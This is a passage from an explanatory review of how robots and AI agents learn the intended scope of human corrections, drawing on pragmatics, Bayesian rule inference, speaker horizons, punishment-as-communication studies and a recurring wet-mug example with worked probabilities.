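Suppose the owner moves the wet mug from the oak table to the tiled floor and says, "Not on wood." The move removes two features, "wooden surface" and "furniture", so Δ is −1 for each, and the move alone can't show which one the owner minded. Suppose the language model predicts with high confidence that the weight for wood should fall by 2, with μ = −2, σ² = 0.1 and Λ = 1. That weight then changes by (−0.1 − 2) / 1.1, or −1.9. For furniture, with μ = 0, σ² = 10 and Λ = 100, the weight changes by −10/1,001, or −0.01. With the comment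 taken into account, nearly all of the correction applies to wood.

The three methods would treat an unmentioned feature differently if the robot had already learned a weight for it. Suppose "furniture" has a weight of −5 from earlier corrections, and the owner now complains only about water. The pragmatic learner in the shapes game would lower the furniture weight further, and the invented comparisons of Peng and colleagues would pull it towards zero. *QuickLAP* would leave it near −5. That is the safest of the three for a single correction, because an owner who complains about one thing has usually not changed their mind about everything else.

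In a simulated drive past a traffic cone and a puddle, *QuickLAP*'s average error in the weights was 0.08, compared with 0.59 when it used only the steering corrections. When the language model only picked out the relevant features, the error was 0.30, so the inferred direction and size of the change mattered too. In most simulations, words alone did about as well as words and steering together, as long as the language model knew what the steering had changed. But when 15 ordinary drivers tried it, combining words and steering gave a significantly lower error than using either alone.

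### How general a feature should be

A language model can also choose how general a feature should be. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, describe a robot that watches someone keep a coffee cup away from a laptop. The robot could learn "avoid laptops" when the person meant to keep liquids away from anything water would damage. Their system has a language model state the intention behind such demonstrations, then uses that statement to decide which new objects count as equivalent. Small changes in the statement's wording can change the scope. If the intention is "pack art supplies", modelling clay belongs with a paintbrush, but if it is "set aside painting supplies", the clay doesn't.

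*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) applies the same idea to spoken corrections. Its system, FLEX, uses a language model to edit the robot's features in up to three ways. When told "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", it adds a feature for closeness to the laptop, widens it to all electronics, and drops an irrelevant feature about a bowl. In principle, this could give the robot the missing "wet thing on bare wood" feature. In simulated tests where the right edit was to widen a feature, FLEX scored 0.91 on a scale from 0 (worst possible behavior) to 1 (best), while a system that could only add features scored 0.59.

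The formal model behind FLEX is Bayesian, with an equal prior for every set of features. But FLEX asks the language model for the best set instead of calculating the posterior, so in practice the prior is the language model's judgment of what is plausible. The paper acknowledges that this fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. Its study would not have exposed the problem, because the 12 participants had to teach preferences chosen in advance, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, for which the common-sense generalization was correct. If an owner cares only about the oak table because it belonged to their grandmother, the robot might protect every wooden surface in the house.

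Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, instead use the language model to supply the likelihood. Their learner considers several possible accounts of how a video game works. For each one, the language model estimates how probable a piece of advice would be from someone who believed that account. Bayes' rule then combines the advice with the learner's own observations. Across ten games, advice helped both people and artificial learners avoid risky moves and make important discoveries sooner. For the mug, the language model would estimate how likely an owner with rule N, M or B is to say "Don't do that", and nobody would have to write out the alternatives by hand.

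The robot could also show the owner what it has concluded. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model find ten features that matter in a domain, such as privacy in moral dilemmas or emotional depth in films. After each of 20 choices, some participants saw the three main conclusions the system was about to draw about their tastes and could correct them. The system then used their corrections as a prior for the features' weights.

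The features themselves helped most, raising prediction accuracy by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films compared with the same number of random dimensions. The table shows what the corrections added.

| How people corrected the conclusions | Moral dilemmas (450 people in all) | Films (449 people in all) |
|---|---|---|
| kept or removed each one | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| chose a level, from "skip" to "love" | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

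The −0.7 is not reliably different from zero, yet people in that group clearly preferred the profile with their corrections to the one without. An owner might likewise approve of the robot's statement "You don't like wet things on wood" even if it doesn't help the robot predict what they will object to next.

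## Instructions, descriptions and what they reveal beyond the present task

An instruction names an action to take, while a description gives general information about what is good or bad. Suppose a household robot has to put down a wet mug. If its owner says "Put it on the steel counter", the robot knows where to put that mug. If the owner says "Water marks wood", the robot has to work out where to put the mug, but it can also apply the remark to vases, towels and every wooden surface in the house.

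The regression that turned typed comments into weights used this difference only to work out which features a comment was about. But the owner's choice to give an instruction or a description is also evidence about the correction's scope, because someone thinking only about tonight's mug has little reason to explain what water does to wood.

### Feedback as a choice from options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice. A person who switches a robot off could have left it running, and a person who says one thing could have said another. To interpret the choice, the robot needs the set of options the person had and a grounding function, which maps each option to the robot behavior it stands for. Switching the robot off stands for staying where it is, and leaving it on stands for whatever it was about to do. The person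 picks option c with probability

P(c | r) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

Here r(c) is the average reward of the behavior that c stands for, the sum covers all the options, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best one. Bayes' rule then turns the choice into a belief about the reward function.

For a verbal correction, the options are all the things the person might have said in that setting. Each option assigns equal probability to every behavior consistent with it. A robot that stands still obeys "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so. Jeon and colleagues therefore describe the language case as equivalent to the rational-speech-act model. The speaker's aim is slightly different, since the owner now chooses words to make the robot behave well rather than to make it believe the right rule, as in the earlier calculations.

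Suppose the mug could go on the pine shelf or the steel counter, which doesn't count as furniture. A place scores 1 if the owner allows the mug there and 0 if not. "Put it on the steel counter" scores 1 under all three rules. "Not on the oak" leaves the robot to pick one of the two places at random, so it scores 1 under N, which allows both, but 0.5 under M and B, which forbid the pine. If the owner can say only these two things and β is 3, an owner with N says "Not on the oak" half the time, while an owner with M or B says it 18% of the time. Hearing "Not on the oak" lowers the probability that the rule forbids the wet vase on the pine from 0.80 to 0.59, because an owner who minded the pine would usually have named the counter.

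A bare "no" also fits the scheme. People praise or scold a robot according to how well it did compared with what they expected, so Jeon and colleagues interpret "Don't do that" as meaning that the person would have preferred the expected behavior to the actual one. The robot still has to guess what the person expected.

People also choose which type of feedback to give. Jeon and colleagues simulated a person who could either nudge a robot onto a new path or switch it off. When every nudge would have taken the robot through lava, the person usually switched it off, and a robot that took the unused nudges into account became more confident that lava was bad. But when the simulated person chose between the two types at random, a robot that treated the choice as informative drew much worse conclusions. An owner who shouts "Stop!" instead of pointing to the counter may think there is no good place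 for the mug, or may just have said the first word that came to mind.

A robot can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) classifies such mistakes and finds that some kinds do no harm on average, while others lead to worse behavior.

### The flight and the reason for it

Many remarks instruct and describe at once. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, give the example of a traveller who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" when that flight is also expensive. A listener who knew only which flight the traveller chose might infer a taste for expensive JetBlue flights. The wording suggests that the airline mattered but leaves open whether the price did, since the traveller could have called it "the expensive flight". Similarly, "the metal counter" and "the counter by the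 sink" may refer to the same place, but only an owner who says "metal" has hinted that the material matters.

Their model is a mixture of two ways of speaking:

P(u | w, s) = α × P_action(u | w, s) + (1 − α) × P_preference(u | w)

Here u is the utterance, w is the speaker's preferences and s is the set of flights on offer. P_action describes a speaker who only wants the listener to pick the best flight now, and P_preference describes one who states preferences regardless of what is on offer. Lin and colleagues call α the speaker's nearsightedness.

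One dataset contains 2,568 messages from 813 games between pairs of online workers. One player, the user, saw weights for eight flight features that were hidden from the other player, and described the best of three flights. Each later round had three new flights, and the other player could either choose one or ask for another message. Both earned more when that player chose correctly without asking, so users had a reason to write messages that would also help in later rounds. Some wrote "i like the flight that is $64", which helps only once. Others listed nearly everything they cared about, and many wrote something in between, such as "one stop that is short".

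The test was how often the inferred preferences identified the best flight in each of 1,000 new sets of three, where random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| What the model takes from a message | Best flight chosen |
|---|---|
| only which flight it names (α = 1) | 52.8% |
| only the preferences it expresses (α = 0) | 57.8% |
| both (α = 0.5) | 59.1% |

The combined model scores 6.3 percentage points higher than one that treats words only as naming an action, but only 1.3 points higher than one that leaves out the action. For comparison, a model given the exact values of three of the eight weights and no information about the others would score 60.2%. The test games were the 91 in which the players scored highest, so the figures would probably be lower for people who explain themselves badly.

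The words helped most early on, because people start with their strongest preferences. Later messages tend to repeat earlier ones, while each new flight people pick gives some information about all eight features. Likewise, an owner's tenth remark about wet wood may give the robot less information than where the owner wants the mug this time.

Lin and colleagues used the same α for every message. A model that used the better reading for each round, chosen in hindsight, reached 62.9%, so telling nearsighted remarks from farsighted ones could improve results. This isn't easy because someone who says "i like the cheap jetblue flight" may like JetBlue or may only be pointing out a flight.

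### How far ahead the speaker is looking

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, give the learner a way to tell. Their speaker chooses words to maximize the listener's reward over a horizon, H, which is the number of choices the listener will make after hearing them. The speaker can see only the situation for the first choice. The value of an utterance is

U = (1/H) × Present + (1 − 1/H) × Future

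where Present is the reward the listener can expect now and Future is the average reward across all the situations that might come up later. With H = 1, only the present counts. As H grows, the speaker cares more about how well the words generalize.

In the mushroom-picking task, mushrooms come in three colors and three textures, and each feature has a value: green is worth +2, blue −2, spotted +1 and striped −1, while red and solid are worth 0. Each patch contains three of the nine kinds. A literal listener who hears "Take the spotted red mushroom" takes it wherever it grows and otherwise picks at random. One who hears "Blue is −2" learns only that value and applies it in every patch.

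The model predicts that speakers should give instructions when their horizon is short and descriptions when it is long. In one simulated patch, a speaker with a short horizon directed the listener to the spotted red mushroom. The speaker warned about blue with a longer horizon and described green with an even longer one, although green made no difference to the current choice. Instructions become more useful when a patch offers more kinds of mushroom, because a single feature is then less likely to pick out the best one.

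A pragmatic listener can reverse this reasoning. An instruction suggests that the speaker has a short horizon, so the listener should conclude only that the named mushroom is better than the others in the patch. A description suggests a longer horizon and a feature that matters in general. The listener doesn't need to know the horizon H in advance, because it can infer H together with the values.

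### Advice for tourists

Sumers and colleagues tested this with 99 people who played mushroom guides. Each guide advised 28 tourists and could see the patch a tourist was about to visit. The tourist then went on alone to zero, one or three unknown patches, for a total horizon of 1, 2 or 4 patches. Guides picked an instruction or a description from menus and never learned how the tourists fared.

The guides mostly gave instructions to tourists who had one patch to visit and mostly described features to the others. Nearly all guides used both forms. The main text reports 96 of 99, but the appendix breakdown gives 93, with three guides who only instructed and three who only described.

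Sumers and colleagues then gave all 2,772 messages to several artificial listeners. The table shows the average reward each would earn in a random later patch, where a perfect picker would earn 1.75. It also shows regret, the reward lost over 25 choices by a learner that combines the advice with its own experience.

| Listener | Reward in later patches | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| gets no advice | not applicable | 12.14 |
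| literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| knows H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

The listener that inferred the horizon did about as well as the one that knew it. It earned slightly more in later patches, probably because the guides didn't follow the theory exactly. For example, a guide who thinks only about the first patch has a short horizon in practice, however many patches the tourist will visit. Sumers and colleagues chose the speaker's reliability, β = 3, because it worked well on these same messages, but any whole number from 2 to 10 gives the inferring listener at least 0.91.

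Almost all of the benefit of pragmatic reasoning came from instructions. It raised the reward from the 1,203 instructions by an average of 0.42, because a literal listener learns nothing from "Take the spotted red mushroom" once that mushroom is out of sight. It lowered the reward from the 1,569 descriptions by 0.07.

The loss arose because the guides were more truthful than the model assumed. A speaker who cares only about the listener's reward should exaggerate when that leads to better picks, for example by saying that spotted mushrooms are worth +2 when they are worth +1. The guides almost always gave the true value. The pragmatic listener expected exaggeration, so it discounted accurate statements. By these figures, a listener that took descriptions literally and reasoned pragmatically only about instructions would have earned about 0.98.

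This suggests that the robot should believe "Water marks wood" and save further inference for instructions like "Put it on the steel counter". However, the guides had just passed a quiz on the value of every feature, whereas an annoyed owner may exaggerate or be wrong about what water does to oiled oak.

### The mug and the owner's horizon

Suppose the only free places tonight are the steel counter and a pile of letters on the floor. "Put it on the steel counter" is certain to get the mug to a good place, so its present value is 1. "No wet things on wood" and "Nothing on the furniture" leave the robot to choose between the counter and the letters, so each has a present value of 0.5.

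We can measure the future value by the share of the rule's forbidden actions that a literal robot would learn to avoid. The instruction covers the two actions involving wet mugs on the oak, which are all of the actions forbidden by N, a fifth of those forbidden by M and a twenty-fifth of those forbidden by B. "No wet things on wood" covers all of M and a fifth of B, and "Nothing on the furniture" covers all of B. The owner says only true things, and β is 5. These values are hypothetical.

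For an owner with rule M and a horizon of 4, the instruction is worth 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0.2 = 0.40, and "No wet things on wood" is worth 1/4 × 0.5 + 3/4 × 1 = 0.875. This owner therefore gives the instruction only 9% of the time, but would give it 92% of the time with a horizon of 1. The table shows what the robot should conclude, starting from the usual priors.

| Owner's horizon | Wet vase forbidden, after "Put it on the steel counter" | Dry book forbidden, after "Put it on the steel counter" | Dry book forbidden, after "No wet things on wood" |
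|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 or 10, equally likely | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

The instruction barely changes the robot's beliefs about the vase and the book if the owner was thinking only about tonight, but it is strong evidence for the narrow rule if the owner was thinking ten actions ahead. "No wet things on wood" always rules out the vase, so how far ahead the owner was thinking affects only what the robot concludes about the book.

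In the last row, the robot also learns about the horizon. The instruction raises the probability that the owner was thinking only about tonight from 0.5 to 0.81, and the general statement lowers it to 0.11. With the earlier threshold of 0.2, the robot keeps avoiding both the vase and the book after the instruction, but puts the book down after the general statement.

### When the horizons differ

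Suppose the owner's rule is M and they were thinking only about tonight, but the robot assumes a horizon of 10. The robot concludes that the vase is probably fine and puts it on the pine, so it under-generalizes. Now suppose the owner's rule is N and they were choosing words for the months ahead, but the robot assumes a horizon of 1. It over-generalizes by keeping the vase off the pine, even though the owner has, by this reasoning, already indicated that only wet mugs on the oak are a problem.

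A robot that assumes too long a horizon generalizes too little from what the owner objected to, and it also generalizes too far from what the owner recommended. Suppose there is a draining rack that was full tonight, and the robot starts with no idea how the owner ranks the oak, the counter and the rack for wet mugs. If an owner with a short horizon names the counter, this shows only that they prefer it to the oak, so there is a 2/3 chance that they also prefer it to the rack. If the robot wrongly believes that the owner was naming the best place for all future evenings, it will be certain that the counter is better than the rack and will put the next mug there even if the rack is empty.

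A listener can do worse by reading too much into a recommendation. In the mushroom simulations in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), the speaker considered only the current patch, but one listener assumed a longer horizon. This listener over-generalized and did worse than a literal one. A listener that inferred the speaker's horizon was more conservative and avoided the problem.

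Assuming a horizon of 4 worked better than assuming 1 with the human guides, but about two-thirds of their messages were for tourists who had more patches to visit. People who see water spreading across a table are probably more like guides with a single patch in mind, so a robot would be unwise to assume a horizon of 4 just because it worked better in the game.

A mismatch can also arise when the speaker expects too much of the listener. Das and colleagues built their drone assistant to plan its alerts over a fixed horizon, which works only if listeners keep inferring what it leaves out. Earlier planners of this kind had been tested only with simulated listeners, which did not consider that the speaker might have overlooked something. An owner who corrects the robot once and says no more about wood may be relying on it to work out the rest, while the robot infers from the silence that nothing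 else matters.

### Lasting corrections and temporary ones

Researchers still use both ideas. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies the options and groundings of Jeon and colleagues to six kinds of feedback, including corrections and descriptions. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same formula for a teacher who also chooses the environments in which to give feedback. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) models someone explaining why something happened as a speaker who wants the listener to act well. On that account, "The ring is there because the mug was wet" is a good explanation if it helps the listener decide what to do next. The paper's examples assume that the speaker knows the true cause and is perfectly cooperative.

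Software agents with long-term memories have to decide which corrections to keep, so the speaker's horizon has become a practical matter. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a memory system that sorts corrections by whether they apply to the current task, apply to a particular kind of situation or should last. It doesn't store corrections for the current task, but it can use them to delete a memory it wrongly kept from an earlier one-off request.

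*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for coding agents, relying on the user's wording. "Be detailed this time" doesn't change a stored preference for short answers, but "from now on, be more detailed" does. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" creates no lasting rule, while "in this project, do not add new dependencies" creates one for the project. If the system can't work out the scope, it stores nothing. This deliberately under-generalizes, which is reasonable when the user can easily repeat the correction.

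Zhou and colleagues had simulated users correct agents during practice tasks, then tested the agents on new tasks without further corrections. With GPT-5.6 Sol on the ClawArena benchmark, the agent broke at least one of the user's preferences in 100% of rounds without memory, 39.2% with the TellOnce memory system and 81.5% with its best rival. Task scores were about the same.

Across three models and two benchmarks, showing the agent only the rules relevant to its task, instead of all of them, reduced violations by just 1.0 to 4.8 percentage points. On ClawArena, checking the agent's work against those rules and asking for revisions reduced violations by a further 15 to 16 points. An agent can therefore infer the right scope and still fail to act on it.

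The violation rate is also a poor measure of over-generalization. It counts applicable preferences that the agent broke, so an agent that extended a rule for one project to every project would be penalized only if doing so broke another preference or lowered its task score.

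## Whether correctors behave like teachers, and what goes wrong when they do not

An owner who snaps "Don't do that" may want to teach the robot a rule or may only want to save the table. The models of teaching and word choice assume that the owner is trying to inform the robot, so their conclusions depend on how well that assumption holds. Experiments on how people punish, teach and interpret punishment partly support the assumption.

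### Rebukes as messages

On one view, people use rewards and punishments as incentives that make an act more or less worth repeating. On another, they use them as messages and expect the learner to work out what the teacher wants. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, designed a task that distinguishes the two strategies.

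Participants trained a virtual dog to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. A trainer who uses praise as a message will praise every correct step. But a dog that maximizes praise can then keep collecting it by walking back and forth along the path, without ever going inside. A trainer who thinks in terms of incentives would prevent this by praising only the dog's arrival, or by punishing wrong moves enough to cancel the praise.

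In the first experiment, 39 people gave feedback on 24 single moves, each by a different dog, on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats. Thirty-six of them gave feedback containing at least one loop that a praise-seeking dog would exploit. Another 80 people did the same task, half with physical feedback, such as shocks and biscuits, and half with only verbal feedback. Loops were about equally common in both groups (36 of 40 and 35 of 40).

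Trainers might remove the loops once they saw a dog exploit them, so Ho and colleagues also had people train dogs that learned during the training. In each version of this experiment, 180 people each trained one of six learning programs. Two programs treated feedback as a sign of what the trainer wanted, and people taught them the whole task. The other four, which were designed to maximize reward, learned to stay on the path but mostly collected praise there instead of entering the house. Their trainers did not respond by praising the intermediate steps less, even though simulated trainers who used incentives could teach all six programs.

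When 41 people trained a dog programmed to improve, their praise faded as it succeeded. After seven days of perfect behavior, the longest loop no longer reliably earned the dog a net reward, though people still praised the individual correct steps.

Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) looked at the same question from the learner's side in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*. People expected harmless punishments with a clear message to work as well as harmful ones, and in some situations preferred the harmless kind. They also expected a punishment to teach more when its message was easier to infer. These results concern what people expect punishment to do, which may differ from what it does.

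Both papers support the idea that a rebuke is a message, but pedagogical sampling makes the stronger assumption that the teacher chose the example to be informative. In the experiments with dogs, the program or the dog supplied each move, and the trainer only responded. Similarly, an owner can mean "that was wrong" without having picked the wet mug as a good example. The evidence therefore justifies the robot in looking for a rule behind the remark, but not in favoring N over B.

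People also differ in what they mean by "wrong". In the first experiment, 15 of the 39 trainers praised moves that led towards the goal and punished those that didn't. Another 16 responded to the kind of place the dog entered, so they praised any step onto the path, even a step backwards. An owner who corrects like the first group might say "Don't do that" about a mug on the steel counter just because the dishwasher would have been better. A robot that took this as a prohibition would over-generalize.

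### Willing teachers who misjudge the learner

People who choose their examples carefully can still fail. In *When teaching breaks down*, Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues (2018) showed 20 adults a machine that lit up only when blocks B and E were both on it, whatever else was there. The adults then made up examples to teach someone who knew nothing about the machine. They gave an average of 8.2 examples, although the task required only three. They rated their confidence that a learner would succeed at 6.05 out of 7.

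Ten learners saw each teacher's examples and predicted what the machine would do with all 31 combinations of blocks. Only half of the 200 learners made at most one mistake. The others got 70.6% right. Aboody and colleagues count this as partial learning because it is above 50%, but always answering "off" would have scored 74%, since the machine stays off for 23 of the 31 combinations.

In their explanations, 42 learners recognized that some combination of blocks mattered but named the wrong one. Another 45 gave the wrong kind of rule, for example that the blocks had to be a certain distance apart or spell an English word. The teachers apparently hadn't thought of such rules, so their examples didn't exclude them.

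A computer model supports this diagnosis. With 30 simple rules as candidates, it identified the right one from 15 of the 20 teachers' examples. With 120 candidates, including mixtures such as "B and either E or C", it identified the right one from only five. Removing the assumption that a teacher had chosen the examples lowered these numbers to 13 and two, at a threshold of 95% certainty. The number of candidate rules therefore mattered much more than the assumption about teaching.

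Aboody and colleagues then gave the same examples to 200 new learners, who had first seen two other machines that also depended on which blocks were present. The average score was 92%, up from about 85% based on the figures above, and only seven learners gave the wrong kind of explanation.

An owner could make the same mistake with the mug. The owner is thinking about water and wood, but the robot may also be considering the time of day, who is in the room or the color of the mug. The owner may stop after two remarks, believing the point is obvious. The owner could help by first saying what kind of rules the house has, for example that most are about damage.

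Teachers do better when learners can respond. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Adaptive Teaching* (2024) reports two experiments with a total of 312 adults. Teachers adjusted their examples to learners' feedback, and learners gave more feedback when the examples didn't fit what they already knew. *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* (2025) found that people learned better from human teachers than from examples chosen by a model of teaching. The standard equations therefore omit some of the things good teachers do, as well as some of the mistakes bad teachers make.

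Those teachers had time to think, unlike an owner watching water spread across a table. Harootonian, Niv and colleagues point out in *Modeling Cognitive Strategies in Teaching* that finding and correcting the gaps in someone's knowledge takes mental effort, and that people sometimes fall back on easier strategies. A hurried owner seems likely to do so. Verbal corrections can also fail if the owner and the robot notice different things. For example, "Not on bare wood" is little use to a robot whose camera can't tell bare wood from varnished. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths found in *Show or Tell?* that explanation was less robust than demonstration to such differences.

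### Why the owner objected

A rebuke can also come from motives that have nothing to do with teaching. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, model an observer who sees an authority punish someone and asks what would make that response attractive. In their model, the authority weighs three things:

U = α_self × U_self + α_target × U_target + α_justice × U_justice

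U_self is what the authority gains or loses, and U_target is the harm to the person punished. U_justice is how well the punishment fits the wrongness of the act. The weights represent the authority's motives. A selfish authority has a high α_self, and one biased against the target has a negative α_target. The observer doesn't know the weights or how wrong the act was, and infers them together using Bayes' rule.

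If the corrector had another motive for a rebuke, the rebuke is weaker evidence that the act was wrong. The mug example shows how this affects generalization. So far, its priors have covered only rules that forbid the mug. Suppose instead that there is a 50% prior probability that no rule forbids it, and that N, M and B share the other 50% in the usual proportions. The owner objects to half of all violations. There is also a probability g that the owner would have complained anyway, perhaps after a bad day at work.

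The probability of a complaint is 1 − 0.5 × (1 − g) if a rule forbids the mug, and g if no rule does. The table shows what the robot should believe after one complaint.

| Chance of a complaint for another reason (g) | No rule against the mug | Wet vase forbidden | Dry book forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

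The ratio of N to M to B is the same in every row, so a suspect motive lowers the probability of all three rules by the same proportion and is not evidence for a narrow rule. The robot should therefore extend the correction less in every direction. When g is 1, the owner was bound to complain, so the robot learns nothing from the complaint.

Radkani and colleagues tested the model with stories about invented societies, in which an authority catches someone "daxing" and takes away all, half or none of their "jats". In the first study, with 358 people, punishment by an authority who cared about justice raised ratings of how wrong an unfamiliar act was by about 1.3 points on a seven-point scale. If the authority didn't particularly care about justice, the effect was about 0.6 points smaller. By these figures roughly half of the effect remained, although the paper describes this as a failure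 to communicate wrongness.

A second study, with 535 people, varied whether the authority was an ally or a competitor of the person who daxed. People learned more about the act when an ally punished it or a competitor let it pass, because those responses went against the authority's bias. The interaction was clear when people knew nothing about the authority's sense of justice and marginal when they believed the authority was just. The robot can learn from silence in the same way. If a relative who dislikes the robot objects to 90% of violations and lets a dry book pass, that silence lowers B from 0.30 to 0.04.

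The evidence on selfishness is weaker. In a third study, with 361 people, participants judged the act equally wrong whether the authority gained or lost by punishing. But they had already read in the stories whether the act was wrong, so they had little to learn from the punishment. The model also predicts an effect on generalization, but none of the studies tested this, because they didn't ask about other acts.

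A corrector may also care about how they look to an audience. *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action* (Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2022) adds a term for how the punisher wants to look, and uses it to explain published experiments in which people punished more when a future partner was watching and less when they would receive a small payment for punishing. An owner who scolds the robot in front of guests may want to look like a careful host, so the robot should raise g.

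Repeating a rebuke doesn't always help. In their final study of invented societies, Radkani and colleagues had people watch an authority harshly punish daxing on four consecutive days. People who were unsure about daxing at first but trusted the authority ended up agreeing with those who had thought it wrong from the start. People who had first thought it harmless still differed from those who had thought it wrong by two points on the seven-point scale, and these two groups also came to disagree about whether the authority was just. A learner that is sure an act is harmless may likewise conclude from a fourth rebuke that the owner is unfair.

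### Which way each mistake leads

So a robot can be wrong about how the example arose, whether anyone was watching, why the owner spoke and which rules are possible. The table compares what the robot would believe after the owner objects to the wet mug with what it should believe. Each pair of numbers gives the probabilities that the wet vase and the dry book are forbidden, in that order.

| The robot assumes | In fact | Robot's belief | Correct belief | Error |
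|---|---|---|---|---|
| the owner drew the mug at random from all forbidden acts | the owner reacted to what was there | 0.36, 0.04 | 0.80, 0.30 | too narrow |
| the owner picked the mug in order to teach | the owner reacted to what was there | 0.30, 0.01 | 0.80, 0.30 | too narrow |
| the owner saw four dry books and let them pass | nobody was home | 0.72, 0.03 | 0.80, 0.30 | too narrow |
| the owner reacted to what was there | the owner picked the mug in order to teach | 0.80, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.01 | too broad |
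| the owner objects only to violations | the owner often complains for other reasons (g = 0.4) | 0.80, 0.30 | 0.51, 0.19 | too broad |
| the rule must be N or B | M is also possible | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.80, 0.30 | too narrow for the vase, too broad for the book |

In the first three mistakes, the robot treats something as evidence when it isn't. The owner didn't choose the mug, and nobody allowed the books. In the next two, the robot ignores a fact about the owner that should have lowered its estimates.

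These are errors in the robot's beliefs, but a wrong belief can still lead to the right action. If the rule happens to be N, a robot that wrongly thinks the owner was teaching will come closer to the truth than one that reasons correctly.

Ignoring a deliberate choice can make the robot's conclusion too narrow as well as too broad. A robot that mistook a helpful "Put it on the steel counter" for a random remark would be too ready to put the vase on the pine.

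The direction of the last error also depends on how the example arose. Without M on the list, a robot that assumes weak sampling gives N a probability of 0.4 and B 0.6, so it avoids both the vase and the book. A robot that assumes strong sampling gives N a probability of 0.94 and puts both down.

### When no candidate fits

More corrections won't necessarily help a robot whose list of candidate rules lacks the true one. Suppose the owner's rule is X, "nothing that leaves marks", and the robot's list has only N, M and B. The owner objects to the wet mug and to the robot dragging the metal bin across the floor, but not to a wet towel on the teak stool. As in *CRAFT*, a verdict that contradicts a rule has a likelihood of 0.05, so one that fits has a likelihood of 0.95.

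All three rules wrongly allow dragging the bin. M and B also wrongly forbid the towel, so N makes the fewest mistakes, and its probability rises from 0.20 to 0.83. The probability that the vase is forbidden falls to 0.17. This is below the usual threshold of 0.2, so the robot puts the vase on the pine, which X forbids. Although the robot has tracked its uncertainty carefully, it has become confident in a rule that failed to predict one of the three verdicts.

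Ordinary Bayesian learners assume that one of their hypotheses is correct and infer which one. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) addresses the possibility that none is. The paper's robot also estimates how well its best hypotheses explain what the person did, and uses this estimate, called situational confidence, to decide how to incorporate the person's input. The method is designed for demonstrations and for physical corrections made while the robot is moving, and the paper demonstrates both uses on an arm with seven joints.

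In the mug example, N gives the three verdicts a joint probability of about 0.05, while a rule that predicted all of them would give 0.86. The robot can use this gap by adding a fourth candidate, "none of these", which treats every verdict as a coin toss. If that candidate starts with a probability of 0.1, the three verdicts raise it to 0.56. The probability that the vase is forbidden is then 0.36 instead of 0.17, so the robot leaves the vase alone.

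The extra candidate keeps the robot from applying a poor explanation to new cases and gives it a reason to ask, but doesn't identify the rule. The robot's predictions would fail in the same way whether a rule was missing or the owner was careless. The difference may show up over time, because a missing rule should produce the same surprises whenever the robot drags the bin.

### Trusting the owner too much or too little

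If a robot can't tell whether its owner is teaching, it helps to know which mistake would be safer. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, study this for robots that learn what people want by watching them. A literal human simply pursues a goal, and a literal robot assumes it is watching such a person. A pedagogic human acts to inform a literal robot, and a pedagogic robot assumes it is watching a pedagogic human.

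In one of their examples, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. Pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed too, a literal human uses each surface half the time, but a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts out thinking grass is as likely to be allowed as not, then sees someone on the pavement. A robot that assumes the human is literal lowers the probability that grass is allowed to 1/3, while one that assumes the human is pedagogic lowers it to zero, which is far too strong a conclusion if the person was just walking.

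Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings always rank in the same order when the human and the robot share the same payoff:

1. pedagogic human, pedagogic robot
2. pedagogic human, literal robot
3. literal human, literal robot
4. literal human, pedagogic robot

Each pairing does at least as well as the one below it. A pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic human, so it does at least as well with that human as a literal robot does. With a literal robot, a pedagogic human does at least as well as a literal human. A literal robot is the best response to a literal human, so it does at least as well with that human as a pedagogic robot does. Taking a teacher literally is therefore never worse than treating someone who isn't teaching as a teacher.

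The mug example produces the same ordering. Suppose the literal owner always reacts to a wet mug, whichever rule is right, while the pedagogic owner chooses one thing to object to from everything the rule forbids, as in one round of the teaching model. The robot then decides whether to avoid a wet vase and whether to avoid a dry book. Avoiding something needlessly has a loss of 1, and violating the rule has a loss of 4.

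| Owner | Robot | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| pedagogic | pedagogic | 0.30 |
| pedagogic | literal | 0.90 |
| literal | literal | 0.90 |
| literal | pedagogic | 1.40 |

The literal robot loses the same amount with both owners because it always avoids both the vase and the book. Compared with the literal robot, the pedagogic robot loses 0.60 less when the owner is teaching and 0.50 more when the owner is not. If the robot had to settle on one assumption, it should assume teaching only if it expected more than about 45% of owners to teach this way.

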